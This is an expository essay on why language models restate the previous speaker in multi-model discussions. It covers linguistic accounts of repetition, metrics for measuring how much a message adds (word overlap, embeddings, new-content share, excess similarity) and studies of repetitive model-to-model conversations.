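# Echoing in language-model discussions: why models repeat the previous speaker, and whether recognising the habit removes it

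## What echoing is, and when repeating another speaker is useful

Echoing is a language model's habit of replying to another speaker by mostly restating what that speaker said. It can happen when a person chats with a model, but it matters most when several models discuss a question among themselves, since no person is there to move the discussion along. Such a discussion is worth running only if the second speaker adds something the first did not, such as an objection or a missing fact. An echo takes up a turn while adding little, and it can leave a reader thinking that two speakers reached the same view separately when one copied the other.

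We need to define echoing before we can explain why models do it, or tell whether a model that can identify an echo when asked will then stop echoing. We also need to say when repetition is useful, because people repeat each other all the time and usually have a reason.

### How a chat model takes a turn

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. To write a message, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces a marker that ends the turn. Models that reason before they answer work the same way, but write out their working first. The text a model receives before it starts writing is its context, which contains the instructions, the earlier messages and any documents. The model carries nothing over from its last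 turn except what is in the context. The other speaker's message is therefore part of the text the model continues, and usually the most recent part.

In *Attribution and Alignment*, Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023) used a simple version of this procedure. They took nine consecutive turns from a transcript of a conversation between two people, put a speaker label before each turn, and added the next speaker's label at the end. The model then generated the tenth turn token by token, stopping at a line break or after 64 tokens. The models they used (GPT-2, DialoGPT and OPT) are older, and current chat systems use special markers instead of these labels and line breaks, but the principle is the same.

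In a discussion between several models, an ordinary program keeps the transcript, decides who speaks next and passes the messages round. For each turn, it builds a context from an instruction (the topic, a name, perhaps a role such as sceptic or treasurer) and the messages so far, asks the model for one message and adds it to the transcript. The participants may be different models or copies of a single model, which researchers call self-play. Many chat formats allow only two parties, a user and an assistant, so the program commonly labels a model's own past messages as the assistant's and everybody else's as the user's. Unless the designer has provided a way to pass, the model has to write something on every turn, even when another message would add nothing.

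### What counts as an echo

An echo is a message that mostly restates the message before it, in the same words or in others. A reply that repeats one claim and then spends a paragraph attacking it is not an echo, because most of its content is new. A bare "agreed" is not an echo either, because it restates nothing. An echo tells the reader little that earlier messages didn't, so it has a low new-content share, which is the fraction of a message's claims that do not follow from what was already said.

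An echo can be verbatim, reusing the previous speaker's words, or a paraphrase, saying the same thing in new words. Paraphrases are harder to catch because a program that only counts shared words will miss them. Either kind may open with agreement ("Yes, exactly") and then explain the other speaker's point back to them, or it may summarise the points already made, often after a "so" or an "in other words", and present the summary as a step forward.

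Repeating the previous speaker is easy to confuse with several similar failures. One is role mirroring, in which an agent (a model acting on someone's behalf) abandons its assigned role and mirrors its partner. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in *Echoing* and call it echoing, but role mirroring is a safer name because repetition and role loss can each happen without the other. For example, an agent assigned to buy a hotel room might start quoting room rates as though it were the hotel. It has lost its role, but the rates may be new information. A debater can also stay in role throughout and still restate its opponent every time.

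A model conforms when it gives up its own answer to match the group's, so detecting conformity means comparing its position before and after. This differs from echoing because a model can switch sides and bring a new argument, or echo a view it held all along. Self-repetition draws on the speaker's own earlier messages. In the human conversations that Molnar and colleagues analysed, people reused single words from their own earlier turns more than from their partner's, but the reverse was true of shared multi-word phrases.

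Linguists also use the word in an older sense. Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, cites Alan Cruttenden's definition of an echo as a repeat that queries what the other person said, typically with rising intonation ("On Chestnut Street?"). This kind of echo is useful because it requests information.

### Why people repeat each other

The obvious rule against repetition is the maxim of quantity, which the philosopher H. P. Grice set out in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice proposed that people who talk to each other generally cooperate towards some purpose, and he listed maxims that follow from this. The maxim of quantity tells speakers to be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Similarly, if Grice is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, rather than two or six. Strictly,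 a pure echo breaks the first half of the maxim, because it supplies no information where the exchange called for some. Later writers often read the maxim instead as a ban on telling people what they already know.

Grice had doubts about his rule against saying too much. He wrote that extra information might merely waste time, but also that it could mislead hearers who look for some particular point in it. Restatement can mislead readers in a similar way. A reader who sees a claim repeated may wonder whether the speaker is doubting it, narrowing it or signalling a change of mind, even though an echo does none of these.

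People often break the supposed ban on redundancy. The computational linguist Marilyn Walker studied 55 dialogues from five hours of a radio phone-in show on personal finance. Her paper *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue* reports that about 12 percent of the utterances are "informationally redundant", meaning that something already said in the conversation entails, presupposes or implies them. Her thesis, *Informational Redundancy and Resource Bounds in Dialogue*, treats this as a paradox, since these utterances look like actions that bring about what is already the case.

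Much of the answer lies in what a listener does with a remark. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that uttering a sentence is only half of contributing to a conversation. The speaker presents something, and the partner then has to give evidence of having understood it, until both believe that the understanding is good enough for their current purposes. The two psychologists listed five kinds of evidence, running roughly from weak to strong:

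- continued attention;
- starting on the relevant next contribution;
- an acknowledgement such as "uh huh";
- a demonstration of what one has understood, for instance by paraphrase;
- a display, which repeats all or part of the other person's words.

On this account, repeating what someone said is strong evidence of having understood it. The account also explains why conversation seldom needs evidence that strong. In one exchange from their corpus of recorded British talk, one speaker asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry, and the other says about a hundred miles. By answering instead of asking for a repeat, she shows that she recognised a question and which question she took it to be. A relevant reply is already evidence of understanding, so the listener doesn't have to restate the question first.

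Clark and Schaefer also saw that acknowledgements could go on forever, since each one would itself need acknowledging. They proposed that people avoid this because they expect each acknowledgement to need less evidence than the one before. For example, when a library caller gives a book number, "F six two", the other person repeats it, the caller says yes, the other person says thanks, and they move on. When two models echo each other, the evidence doesn't get weaker in this way if each message restates the last one in full, and nothing moves the conversation to its next topic.

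People want more evidence that they have been understood when a mistake would cause more trouble. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, replaced the old idea that speakers save their own effort with a principle of least collaborative effort, in which both parties try to minimise the total work they do from starting a contribution to accepting it. Repeating five digits takes little effort and can save everyone the greater trouble of a wrong number. In the British directory-enquiry calls they cite, customers repeated the number back over 70 percent of the time. Clark and Brennan also stressed the medium. Speech fades, but either party can reread a written message, a property they call reviewability. A model in a discussion works from written messages, so it cannot mishear the previous one. The exact words are also in its context and every other participant's, which removes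 most of the reason to repeat them.

Misunderstanding is still possible, and here Walker's ordering of the evidence is more helpful than Clark and Schaefer's. In *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, Walker (1992) notes that a repetition shows only that the listener was attending and heard the words. A paraphrase also shows how the listener understood them, and a stated inference shows what the listener thinks follows. The difference between repetition and these other responses should be larger for a language model, since reproducing a sentence from the context shows almost nothing about what the model will do with it. Even a fluent paraphrase is weaker evidence of understanding than correctly using the claim in the next step of an argument.

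Walker was also interested in acceptance, since a listener may understand a proposal and still reject it. Speakers therefore look for signs of both. On the phone-in show, the host tells a caller that she can move some retirement money "without penalty", and she says "without penalty" back to him. Her reply adds no information, but in context it suggests that she has accepted the point as well as heard it. Nearly all the repetitions that Walker coded came directly after the other speaker's remark. They made up 54 of the 93 redundant utterances in that position, alongside 15 paraphrases and 24 inferences, but only six of the 81 elsewhere.

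Walker found that when speakers repeated a statement to show they accepted it, they tended to use flattened or stepped-down pitch, which marks the statement as old information. Written text lacks this signal, so when a model restates a claim in a full declarative sentence, it looks like a new assertion.

Other redundant remarks help people work within the limits of human thought. Walker observes that a ban on redundancy wrongly assumes, among other things, that people can always draw on everything they know and that they reach every conclusion their knowledge supports. For example, someone may suggest walking along Walnut Street and add that it is shorter, even though their companion knows this, because the companion may not have it in mind while deciding. *Limited Attention and Discourse Structure* (Walker, 1995) gives a longer example, in which a host and a caller establish early on that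 all her certificates of deposit run for six months. After a digression into retirement investments, the host repeats that the certificates all run for six months, then objects to having all his eggs in one basket. The reminder makes his objection easier to follow.

Walker argues against another explanation, which she calls the dead air hypothesis: people on the radio repeat things because they can't think of anything to say and must avoid silence. Redundant utterances also occur off the air, and they are not associated with the pauses and "uhs" of someone who is stalling. She conceded in 1992 that stronger evidence would require testing whether people repeat the important propositions in particular. The hypothesis looks weak for people, but it may suit language models better because they usually have to produce a message on every turn, though that would need its own evidence.

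Walker's counts all come from conversations in which an expert advises a caller about tax rules and sums of money. Both speakers have good reason to check what was said, so the share might be different in a debate or a planning meeting. Still, some repetition seems to be welcome more widely. Molnar and colleagues review studies in which people preferred artificial dialogue that reused more of their language, and others in which too much reuse made the dialogue sound unnatural.

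### A test for useful repetition

These writers' cases suggest that a repetition is useful when it confirms, corrects, selects or prepares a next step, although none of the writers set out to judge machine messages.

Repeating what someone said can confirm it, as when a caller repeats a telephone number. This is useful when someone could get a detail wrong and the other party needs to know that they haven't. It is rarely necessary in written discussion, but it is useful for an agent to repeat the amount and the account before it pays an invoice.

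A correction often repeats everything except the part that was wrong. Clark and Brennan quote a speaker who uncertainly calls a man "Annegra", and the partner replies "Yeah, Allegra". In another of their examples, a man gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, hears it repeated as "forty-one", and answers "nine". Hearing the number repeated let him correct an error that would otherwise have gone into the records.

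Selecting means taking up part of what the other person said and leaving the rest. In Walker's example, one speaker says that there is a man in the garage, and the other replies that there is *something* in the garage. The reply follows logically from the original claim but still rejects it, because it repeats the garage but not the man. Selection can also be friendly. A speaker who picks one argument out of five and says that the decision depends on it gives the others new information, even if they have already heard the argument.

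Repetition can also prepare a next step, as it does with the six-month certificates and in Walker's example of a caller who has to choose between a lump sum of around $17,000 and an annuity of $125.45 a month. The host tells her to take the lump sum. He then says that she is "only getting 1500 a year", which she could have worked out for herself, and that it would be no trouble to get 10 percent on 17,000, which is $1,700. He restates the annuity as a yearly figure so that the two can be compared.

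That last case shows a weakness in any definition based on logic alone. By Walker's criterion, the yearly figure is redundant because it follows from the monthly one, but so is every proof once someone has stated the axioms. Anyone counting new claims therefore has to decide how much inference makes a conclusion new, and it seems sensible to count conclusions that a reader would have needed some effort to reach. Summaries also vary in usefulness. After forty messages, a summary of what remains in dispute picks out the points that matter and prepares participants for a vote. It is hard to see what a summary could do after a single message of three sentences.

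### A worked example

Suppose two models are discussing whether a school district should move to a four-day week. Speaker A writes: "A four-day week saves the district money on buses and heating. It helps rural schools recruit teachers. But it means working parents need childcare on the fifth day." Speaker B replies in five sentences.

| Speaker B's sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "You're right that closing for a day would cut what the district spends on transport and energy." | Agreement followed by restatement (A's claim about money) |
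| "It would also make jobs in country schools more attractive to teachers." | Paraphrase echo (A's claim about recruitment) |
| "But it leaves working parents needing childcare on the fifth day." | Verbatim echo (A's claim about childcare) |
| "So the real question is how to balance savings and recruitment against the burden on families." | Summary offered as a contribution |
| "Pupils who rely on school lunches would also lose a meal every week." | New claim |

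Four of the reply's five sentences restate A, so the message as a whole is an echo, even though the last sentence makes a good new point. Its polite, orderly style makes the repetition easier to miss. None of the four sentences passes the test, because they correct nothing and confirm details that nobody was in danger of losing. The summary looks the most like thinking because it uses "so" and "real question", but A had already used "but" to contrast the benefits with the burden. The summary also repeats all three of A's points instead of selecting among them. The claim about lunches doesn't depend on any of the four sentences and would be just as clear without them.

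A better reply could be: "Childcare is the weak point, and since some of the same families would also lose a school lunch, the district should spend part of the bus savings on keeping one building open that day." The opening clause acknowledges A and chooses which of A's three claims to pursue. The reply then uses the lost lunches as a reason to keep a building open. Repeating the bus savings is also useful, because they would pay for a proposal that A had not made.

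B could also have stayed much closer to A's wording without echoing. "It saves money on buses, but not on heating, if the gym stays open for sports" takes most of its content from A's first sentence. A program that counts shared words would probably score this reply as more repetitive than the paraphrase in the table, even though only this reply corrects A.

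## How to measure whether a message adds anything

A count of shared words ranks the correction about heating as more repetitive than the paraphrase about teachers, because eight of the correction's 15 different words also appear in speaker A's message, compared with three of the paraphrase's 12. Better measures exist, but each fails in some cases, so it helps to know what a measure can detect before relying on its scores.

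### Shared words

Word overlap is the fraction of a reply's different words that also occur in the previous message. If R is the set of words in the reply and P is the set of words in the previous message, then:

word overlap = |R ∩ P| / |R|

One measure is the share of the different words in a reply that also appear in the previous message. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, used this kind of count to study how far models adopt their users' wording, which is similar to echoing but not the same.

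Almost any two English messages share words such as "the" and "on", so a stricter count uses word sequences. It is the fraction of runs of three consecutive words in the reply that also occur in the previous message. The table applies both counts to three sentences replying to A's message about the four-day week, treating "four-day" as one word. B wrote the first two, and the third is a rebuttal that B might have written instead.

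| Sentence | Word overlap | Three-word runs shared | Adds a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "But it leaves working parents needing childcare on the fifth day." | 9 of 11 (0.82) | 3 of 9 (0.33) | No |
| "It would also make jobs in country schools more attractive to teachers." | 3 of 12 (0.25) | 0 of 10 (0) | No |
| "A four-day week saves the district no money on buses or heating." | 10 of 12 (0.83) | 5 of 10 (0.50) | Yes |

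The rebuttal has the highest score on both measures, although it contradicts A. The paraphrase echo scores close to zero. Even the verbatim echo loses six of its nine runs because B changed two words. A long shared run is therefore good evidence of copying, but a low score doesn't rule copying out.

In *MPCEval*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure the share of a reply's words that don't appear in recent turns. They note that this measure fails to detect when a speaker raises an unrelated subject using words already used in those turns. They treat both ends of the scale as failures, since a reply with no new words is probably repetition and one with only new words has probably changed the subject.

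Weighting words reduces the influence of common ones such as "the" and "on", but it creates another problem. *MT-PingEval* (2026) uses TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight when it is frequent in one passage and rare elsewhere. The weights come from the dialogue itself, so a term that recurs because the speakers are developing an argument counts for less. As the paper acknowledges, models that change topic often or stop early then get higher novelty scores than models that pursue one line of reasoning.

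### Sentence embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two embeddings r and p, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (r · p) / (‖r‖ ‖p‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries, and the denominator divides out the lists' lengths. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. "Jobs in country schools" and "rural schools recruit teachers" share few words but should have similar embeddings, so this measure can find echoes that are paraphrased.

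Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, applied this similarity measure to consecutive messages in simulated chatrooms and in human chats. Among the simulated conversations, those on debate topics had the highest similarity. Part of a high score may therefore come from the topic rather than from echoing.

It is also hard to say what similarity score counts as high. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 models' answers to open-ended prompts. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. These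 were separate answers to a prompt, so the figures don't carry over directly to a message and its reply, but a score above 0.8 is clearly not enough on its own to identify an echo.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well cosine similarity predicts whether two answers share an idea. For their median prompt, a randomly chosen pair that shared an idea had higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair that didn't about 73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. That makes similarity useful over thousands of messages but weak evidence about any single one. The rebuttal in the table would probably score high on similarity too, because it has the same subject as A's message and differs mainly by a "no".

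### Counting new claims

New-content share measures whether a reply adds anything more directly. Split the message into claims, check whether each one follows from what speakers have already said, and divide the number of new claims by the number of all claims:

new-content share = new claims / all claims

The check relies on entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must also accept the second. "The district saves money on buses and heating" entails "the district saves money on buses", but not "the district saves £40,000 on buses", so the figure would be new.

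The closest existing method is in *CIG* (Chen, Lau and Frermann, 2026), which studied how much each remark adds to televised debates and community meetings. A language model splits each remark into short claims that make sense by themselves, replacing words like "it" with what they refer to. The program then retrieves the most similar claims from earlier in the discussion, and a model decides whether each one is equivalent to the new claim, contradicts it, entails it, is entailed by it or is unrelated. For new-content share, a claim is old if an earlier claim is equivalent to it or entails it, while a contradiction counts as new. Under these rules, the rebuttal scores 1 and both of B's sentences in the table score 0.

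This method has to be changed before it can find echoes, though. Chen and colleagues wanted to track what each speaker believes, so when their program updates its record, it compares a claim only with others from the same speaker. If B repeats A's point for the first time, the program stores it as a new entry. An echo measure needs to compare B's claim with those of other speakers. Their extraction step also removes hedges, turning "I feel that maybe the transport cost is too high" into "The transport cost is too high". That makes claims easier to match, but a speaker who replies "maybe" to a confident claim has narrowed it, and the stripped version would look like an echo.

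The program also links each new claim to at most one earlier claim. It would therefore count a conclusion as new if it follows only from several earlier claims together, even when the speaker has only joined two of the other person's points with "and".

How far back the comparison goes also matters, because a reply can avoid echoing the previous message and still repeat something from ten messages earlier. In the debates, Chen and colleagues varied what GPT-5 could see while it rated novelty on a four-point scale. Compared with the ratings it gave when it saw a summary of the earlier discussion, its ratings moved by an average of 0.65 points when it saw only the last three remarks and 0.35 points when it saw the full transcript. It is therefore worth calculating the share twice, once against the previous message and once against everything so far.

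Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how much each remark advanced the discussion. The ratings correlated at 0.71 with the number of claims in a remark, 0.72 with the number of changes it made to the record, and 0.60 with the number of previously unused words. But they also correlated at 0.70 with the remark's length, so much of the agreement may simply reflect that longer remarks contain more. New-content share divides by the number of claims, so a speaker cannot raise it by writing more of the same, but we can't tell from these correlations how well it would match people's ratings.

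A high share of new content doesn't make up for irrelevance. "Penguins can't fly" would be entirely new to the school discussion, but it has nothing to do with the question. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict the ratings from separate scores for novelty, relevance and breadth, using the lowest score worked better than using the average.

### When two speakers would have said the same thing anyway

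If one model says that time is a river and a second model replies that time is a river, the second might well have said so without echoing the first. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers used a river, even though none of the models had seen another's answer.

This is the main confound in measuring echoes, and it is most obvious in self-play, where both speakers are copies of one model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) show how large it could be. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. Using different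 models in a discussion therefore reduces the confound less than one might hope.

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much of this likeness comes from the models. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of unrelated answers as their reference point, and almost any two answers to the same request would look alike by comparison. Some convergence remains in a fairer comparison, where the original pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither team measured how alike people's answers would be. The dispute matters less for a study of echoing, because a shared request and shared tendencies both make messages similar without any copying, and a good baseline has to include both.

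Excess similarity supplies that baseline. Take the actual reply and measure its similarity to the previous message. Then give the same model the same instructions and the same earlier messages, but withhold the previous message, and have it write several replies. Measure how similar these are to the message that the model didn't see, and subtract their average:

excess similarity = s(actual reply, previous message) − mean of s(blind reply, previous message)

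Here s is whichever similarity measure the study uses, and a blind reply is one written with the message withheld. If a model would have said "river" without seeing the message, the blind replies will contain it too, and the excess will be close to zero. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) uses a related comparison for agents exploring a shared space, separating agreement due to talking from agreement due to having seen the same things.

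Blevins and colleagues had models replace one speaker in an existing conversation, then compared each reply with the person's original reply and with a random remark from the same collection. The person's reply suggests how much repetition was appropriate at that point in the conversation, which blind replies cannot show. However, neither baseline separates copying from the model's own habits.

### What else changes when a message disappears

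Withholding a message prevents the model from copying it, but also hides the topic. If the previous speaker has just brought up school lunches, a blind reply is unlikely to mention them. The actual reply will then have a high excess similarity even if its argument is original, because it is on the same topic as the message.

A second control deals with this by substituting a message on the same topic from another conversation. The model replies to the substitute, and the researcher measures how similar those replies are to the original message. If replies to the original are more similar to it, the excess comes from the original's particular content, since the model had the topic and a message to answer in both cases. The substitute should make different points from the original. Otherwise, replies that echo the substitute could also resemble the original, which would hide the copying the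 control is meant to reveal.

The layout of the prompt can also affect the measurement. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how models use records of past conversations, compared prompts that had the same messages under different headings. Changing only the heading shifted the models' use of those messages by 10 to 14 percentage points. If a researcher deletes a message along with its label and heading, some of the effect may therefore come from removing the label or heading.

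*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) offers a good design for separating the effects of a message's content, its presence and its apparent speaker. The study did not measure echoing, but how messages between players affect the probability of a model's next move in simple games. The researchers kept the history of each game fixed and changed only the current message. The model saw its partner's real message, unrelated filler text, the same filler laid out as a partner's message, or no message. They also swapped the labels, so that one player's words appeared under the other's name. Applied to echoing, the filler would show what happens when there is something to answer but nothing relevant to copy, and the swapped labels would show whether it matters who seems to have written the message.

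Excess similarity alone doesn't show whether a message adds anything, so it needs to be read alongside new-content share. A sharp rebuttal has to mention what it rebuts, so it will usually be closer to the previous message than a blind reply and have a positive excess. Two copies of a model may also independently produce the same three points, in which case the excess is near zero even though the second message is useless to the reader.

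### Scoring the school-week reply

Counting each of B's five sentences as one claim, only the one about school lunches is new:

new-content share = 1 / 5 = 0.2

For the rest, suppose that the whole reply has a cosine similarity of 0.82 to A's message, and that replies written without A's message average 0.70. These similarities are invented, to show the arithmetic:

excess similarity = 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12

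Most of the 0.82 would then come from the topic and from what the model tends to say about four-day weeks. Suppose also that replies to a substitute message average 0.75, another invented number. The excess falls from 0.12 to 0.07, because 0.05 of it came from having a message on the topic to answer. A real study would repeat this over many messages, because replies vary between attempts and could differ by 0.07 by chance.

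The new-content share depends on how finely one splits the message. B's first sentence mentions both transport and energy, and counting those as separate claims gives one new claim in six, or 0.17. The summary is harder to classify. A's message doesn't strictly entail that "the real question" is how to balance savings against the burden on families, so a literal-minded judge could call it new and double the share from 0.2 to 0.4.

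### Asking a model to judge

Reading thousands of messages this closely is slow, so researchers often have another language model do it. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the topic, a summary of the earlier discussion, the three preceding remarks and some worked examples, then asked it to rate each remark. On their novelty scale, 1 means repetition, paraphrase or common knowledge, and 4 means an idea that opens a new direction. An obvious point that nobody has yet made would also get a 1, so the bottom rating covers more than echoing.

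Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with people's, but people don't fully agree with each other. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha for novelty was 0.51 in the debates and 0.58 in the community meetings, even after they dropped ten of their 88 raters for consistently disagreeing with the others.

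GPT-5's novelty ratings differed from the average human rating by a mean of 0.59 points in the debates and 0.56 in the meetings. Human raters differed from the other raters by 0.64 and 0.60. This is encouraging, but the comparison probably favors the model. Some remarks had only two raters, so a person's rating might be compared with just one other rating, while the model's was compared with an average.

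Average error can also hide the mistakes that matter most. A judge that rated every message as moderately novel might have a small average error but never find an echo. It is more informative to report what fraction of human-labelled echoes the judge finds and how often it flags messages that people consider new. The recognition rate also requires these human labels, because a model's blind spots would otherwise affect both the labels and the model's recognition of echoes.

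There is good reason to expect a judge to excuse echoes. It could mistake B's summary for analysis, for instance. In one case that Zhang and colleagues examined, two automatic judges rated a generated message as engaging and marked down a human one, although the two messages introduced comparably new ideas. One case proves little, but it shows how judges asked about general quality can reward style. Jiang and colleagues found that model judges matched human quality ratings less well on answers that the human raters disagreed about, and people could well disagree about whether a summary adds anything.

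*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) warns that judges' ratings also change with the prompt, the model version and random variation between runs. Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, averaged three scores when they used a model to look for inconsistencies in dialogue. Averaging reduces random variation but not consistent bias. They relied on earlier studies as evidence that their judge agreed with people, instead of testing this agreement on their own material.

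Schaeffer and colleagues made their judge, Claude Fable 5, easier to check by asking it to name what each metaphor compared time to, which a reader can verify against the text. A separate copy that saw only the answers agreed on the main comparison in 100 of 100 cases from one set and 96 of 100 from another, but both readers were the same model, so they could make the same mistake. To detect echoes, we can similarly ask the judge to list each claim and quote the earlier sentence that entails it, or say that there is none. A person can then check a sample of its answers, including the claims it called new, without guessing what the judge meant by "adds little".

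## How much language models echo in conversation

The studies that come closest to measuring echoing suggest that models repeat each other a good deal in long, open-ended conversations, and that the amount depends heavily on the model. They measured things such as how similar consecutive messages are, how often two models get stuck on the same words, or how often an agent slips into its partner's role, but not what fraction of messages are echoes. The most direct way to find that fraction would be to collect a large number of discussions between models, work out the new-content share of every message and count the messages that add almost nothing.

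### Simulated chatrooms

Bian and colleagues came closest to measuring echoing, because they compared each message with the one before it. They ran 4,400 chatroom conversations using eight models: GPT-4o, o3, an older instruction-following version of GPT-3.5, three Llama models and two DeepSeek models. In each chat, one model played all the participants, usually two to eight. Each participant had a short description of a person to play. They took turns in a fixed order, writing two or three sentences at a time on topics such as whether government surveillance is necessary.

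The human chats came from PersonaChat and TopicalChat, two large collections of typed conversations between pairs of paid online workers. For all eight models, consecutive messages were more alike in the simulated chats than in the human ones. The o3 and DeepSeek models scored slightly lower than the rest but still higher than people. All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but with tens of thousands of messages even a tiny difference would be, so the p-values don't show that the gap is large.

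The models were instructed to answer "Stay silent" if their message would be repetitive or irrelevant, or if the topic seemed finished. In the example transcript that accompanies the study, five characters played by o3 speak in strict order for 30 messages, so it seems that none of them ever gave that answer.

That transcript, about reviving extinct species, contains some clear echoes. In the sixth message, a teacher proposes matching every dollar spent on cloning with one for restoring habitats. Each of the next four speakers opens by approving of this idea in slightly different words. One adds that the work should help an endangered turtle, and the next asks for long-term monitoring and public reports before she would support a small pilot. The speaker after her, a volunteer firefighter, approves of matching the funds, wants ordinary people to be able to check the results, and would accept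 a small pilot. His message is a paraphrase echo because all three points were in the one before it.

Later the group stops discussing cloning and plans a volunteer workday at a wetland. The messages contain many new details, including shovels, a 200-gallon water tank and a salsa playlist. This part of the conversation would score well on a count of new claims, although it has little to do with the ethics of cloning.

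The human chats are only a loose comparison. The workers in PersonaChat each had a different invented personality to talk about, and those in TopicalChat had articles to read, sometimes different ones, so both groups were given different things to say. The models had a set topic, in many chats a debate question, which was the kind of topic that produced the most similar messages. The human chats were also always between two people, although Bian and colleagues allowed for this by using only two-participant chats when they compared individual models with people. They did not adjust for the length of messages, and they had no blind replies to show how alike two copies of a model would have been anyway. They acknowledge that crowd workers' chats miss much of real conversation, but argue that the gap is clear enough to hold despite this. That seems right for the direction of the result, but its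 size could be quite different if the models were compared with a group of people arguing about surveillance.

Consecutive messages were also more alike when the model had invented the characters itself than when it played characters that people had written. Some of the similarity may therefore come from characters who would all say much the same thing, rather than from one speaker copying another.

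Bian and colleagues also compared every pair of messages among the first 30 in each chat and found that messages became more similar as the conversation went on. They describe the later turns as repetitive and full of "empty verbiage". It isn't clear whether people's messages would also become more similar over 30 messages, because most of the human chats are shorter, averaging about 15 messages in PersonaChat and 22 in TopicalChat.

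The rise may come partly from the models not changing the subject. Keywords from the first seven turns stayed more prominent in the simulated chats than in the human ones. In one example, a speaker mentions a park, and everyone afterwards talks about picnics and relaxing there without suggesting anywhere else to go. Such messages would raise the similarity score even if each added a new detail about the park instead of echoing the last message. The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did, which fits a habit of approving the last message before adding to it.

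Echoing seemed to increase in larger groups, though the evidence is weak. In chats run with Llama 3.1 8B, similarity between consecutive messages fell as the group grew from two participants to four, then rose as it grew towards 32. Bian and colleagues suggest that this rise may reflect echoing. But chats with 32 participants ran to as many as 150 messages, compared with 30 for groups of five or fewer. Since similarity rises over a conversation anyway, the extra length could account for some or all of the increase.

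Blevins and colleagues made a better comparison with humans by having each model answer a message that a person had also answered. They found that the sixteen models often matched the style of the conversation more closely than the person did. Larger models and models with instruction training did this less. The closer matching makes it less likely that the chatroom result is only an effect of mismatched topics, but the study measured style, not content.

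### Getting stuck on the same words

Two models can also end up passing almost the same text back and forth. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B take turns continuing each other's text, 25 times each, without instructions. Each model received only the other's latest output, which was limited to 50 tokens, or a few dozen words. The researchers ran 50 conversations, each starting from a different sentence. Ten sentences each came from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers and novels, and GPT-4o wrote the other ten.

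Maiti and colleagues read the 50 conversations and found that the models fell into repetition in 35 of them. One of these moved from train stations at night to coffee shops. Then a model began listing places it liked to go, including the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office and the local library, and both models kept producing similar sentences. The researchers also built an automatic detector that flagged a conversation when the difference between consecutive outputs stayed below a cutoff for several steps. Of the four measures of difference they tried, embeddings gave the clearest signal.

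These loops are verbatim echoes, but the conditions were very different from an ordinary discussion. Both models were base models, trained to continue text rather than hold a conversation. Such a model tends to continue a list of places by adding another, and the 50-token limit often cut an output off mid-sentence, leaving the other model to finish it. Each model received only the last output, so it could not detect that the same sentences had been repeating for ten turns.

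Maiti and colleagues also left out an important control, in which each model continues its own text for the same number of steps. A single base model might well get stuck in the same way, and then the loop would have little to do with having a partner. The 15 conversations that avoided repetition weren't necessarily better, since some jumped abruptly to computer code, lists or numbers.

More recent chat models with instructions can become repetitive too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including school uniforms, the death penalty and the four-day working week. One model supported a proposal and the other opposed it. They paired different models and also had each model debate a copy of itself. Most were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nemotron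 3 Nano, along with Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5.

Researchers tracked repeated wording with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. It runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap between consecutive turns rose until it levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85. For Grok and Claude, it rose only from about 0.13 to about 0.2.

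Ko and Geiping don't specify whether "consecutive turns" are messages from the two partners or successive messages from the same one. An overlap of 0.8 would mean that the reply was mostly copied from the previous speaker in the first case, but that the agent was mostly repeating itself in the second. Either way, the high-scoring models had largely stopped producing new sentences in their debates, while Grok and Claude had not.

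In several cases, similarity in meaning, measured with embeddings, stayed flat or fell while word overlap rose. Ko and Geiping conclude that the models kept expressing distinct content with more of the same words. That is hard to reconcile with the highest overlap scores, because two messages that share four-fifths of their wording have little room for different content. Similarity in meaning may also have stayed flat because it was already high, as expected when both speakers are discussing the same topic.

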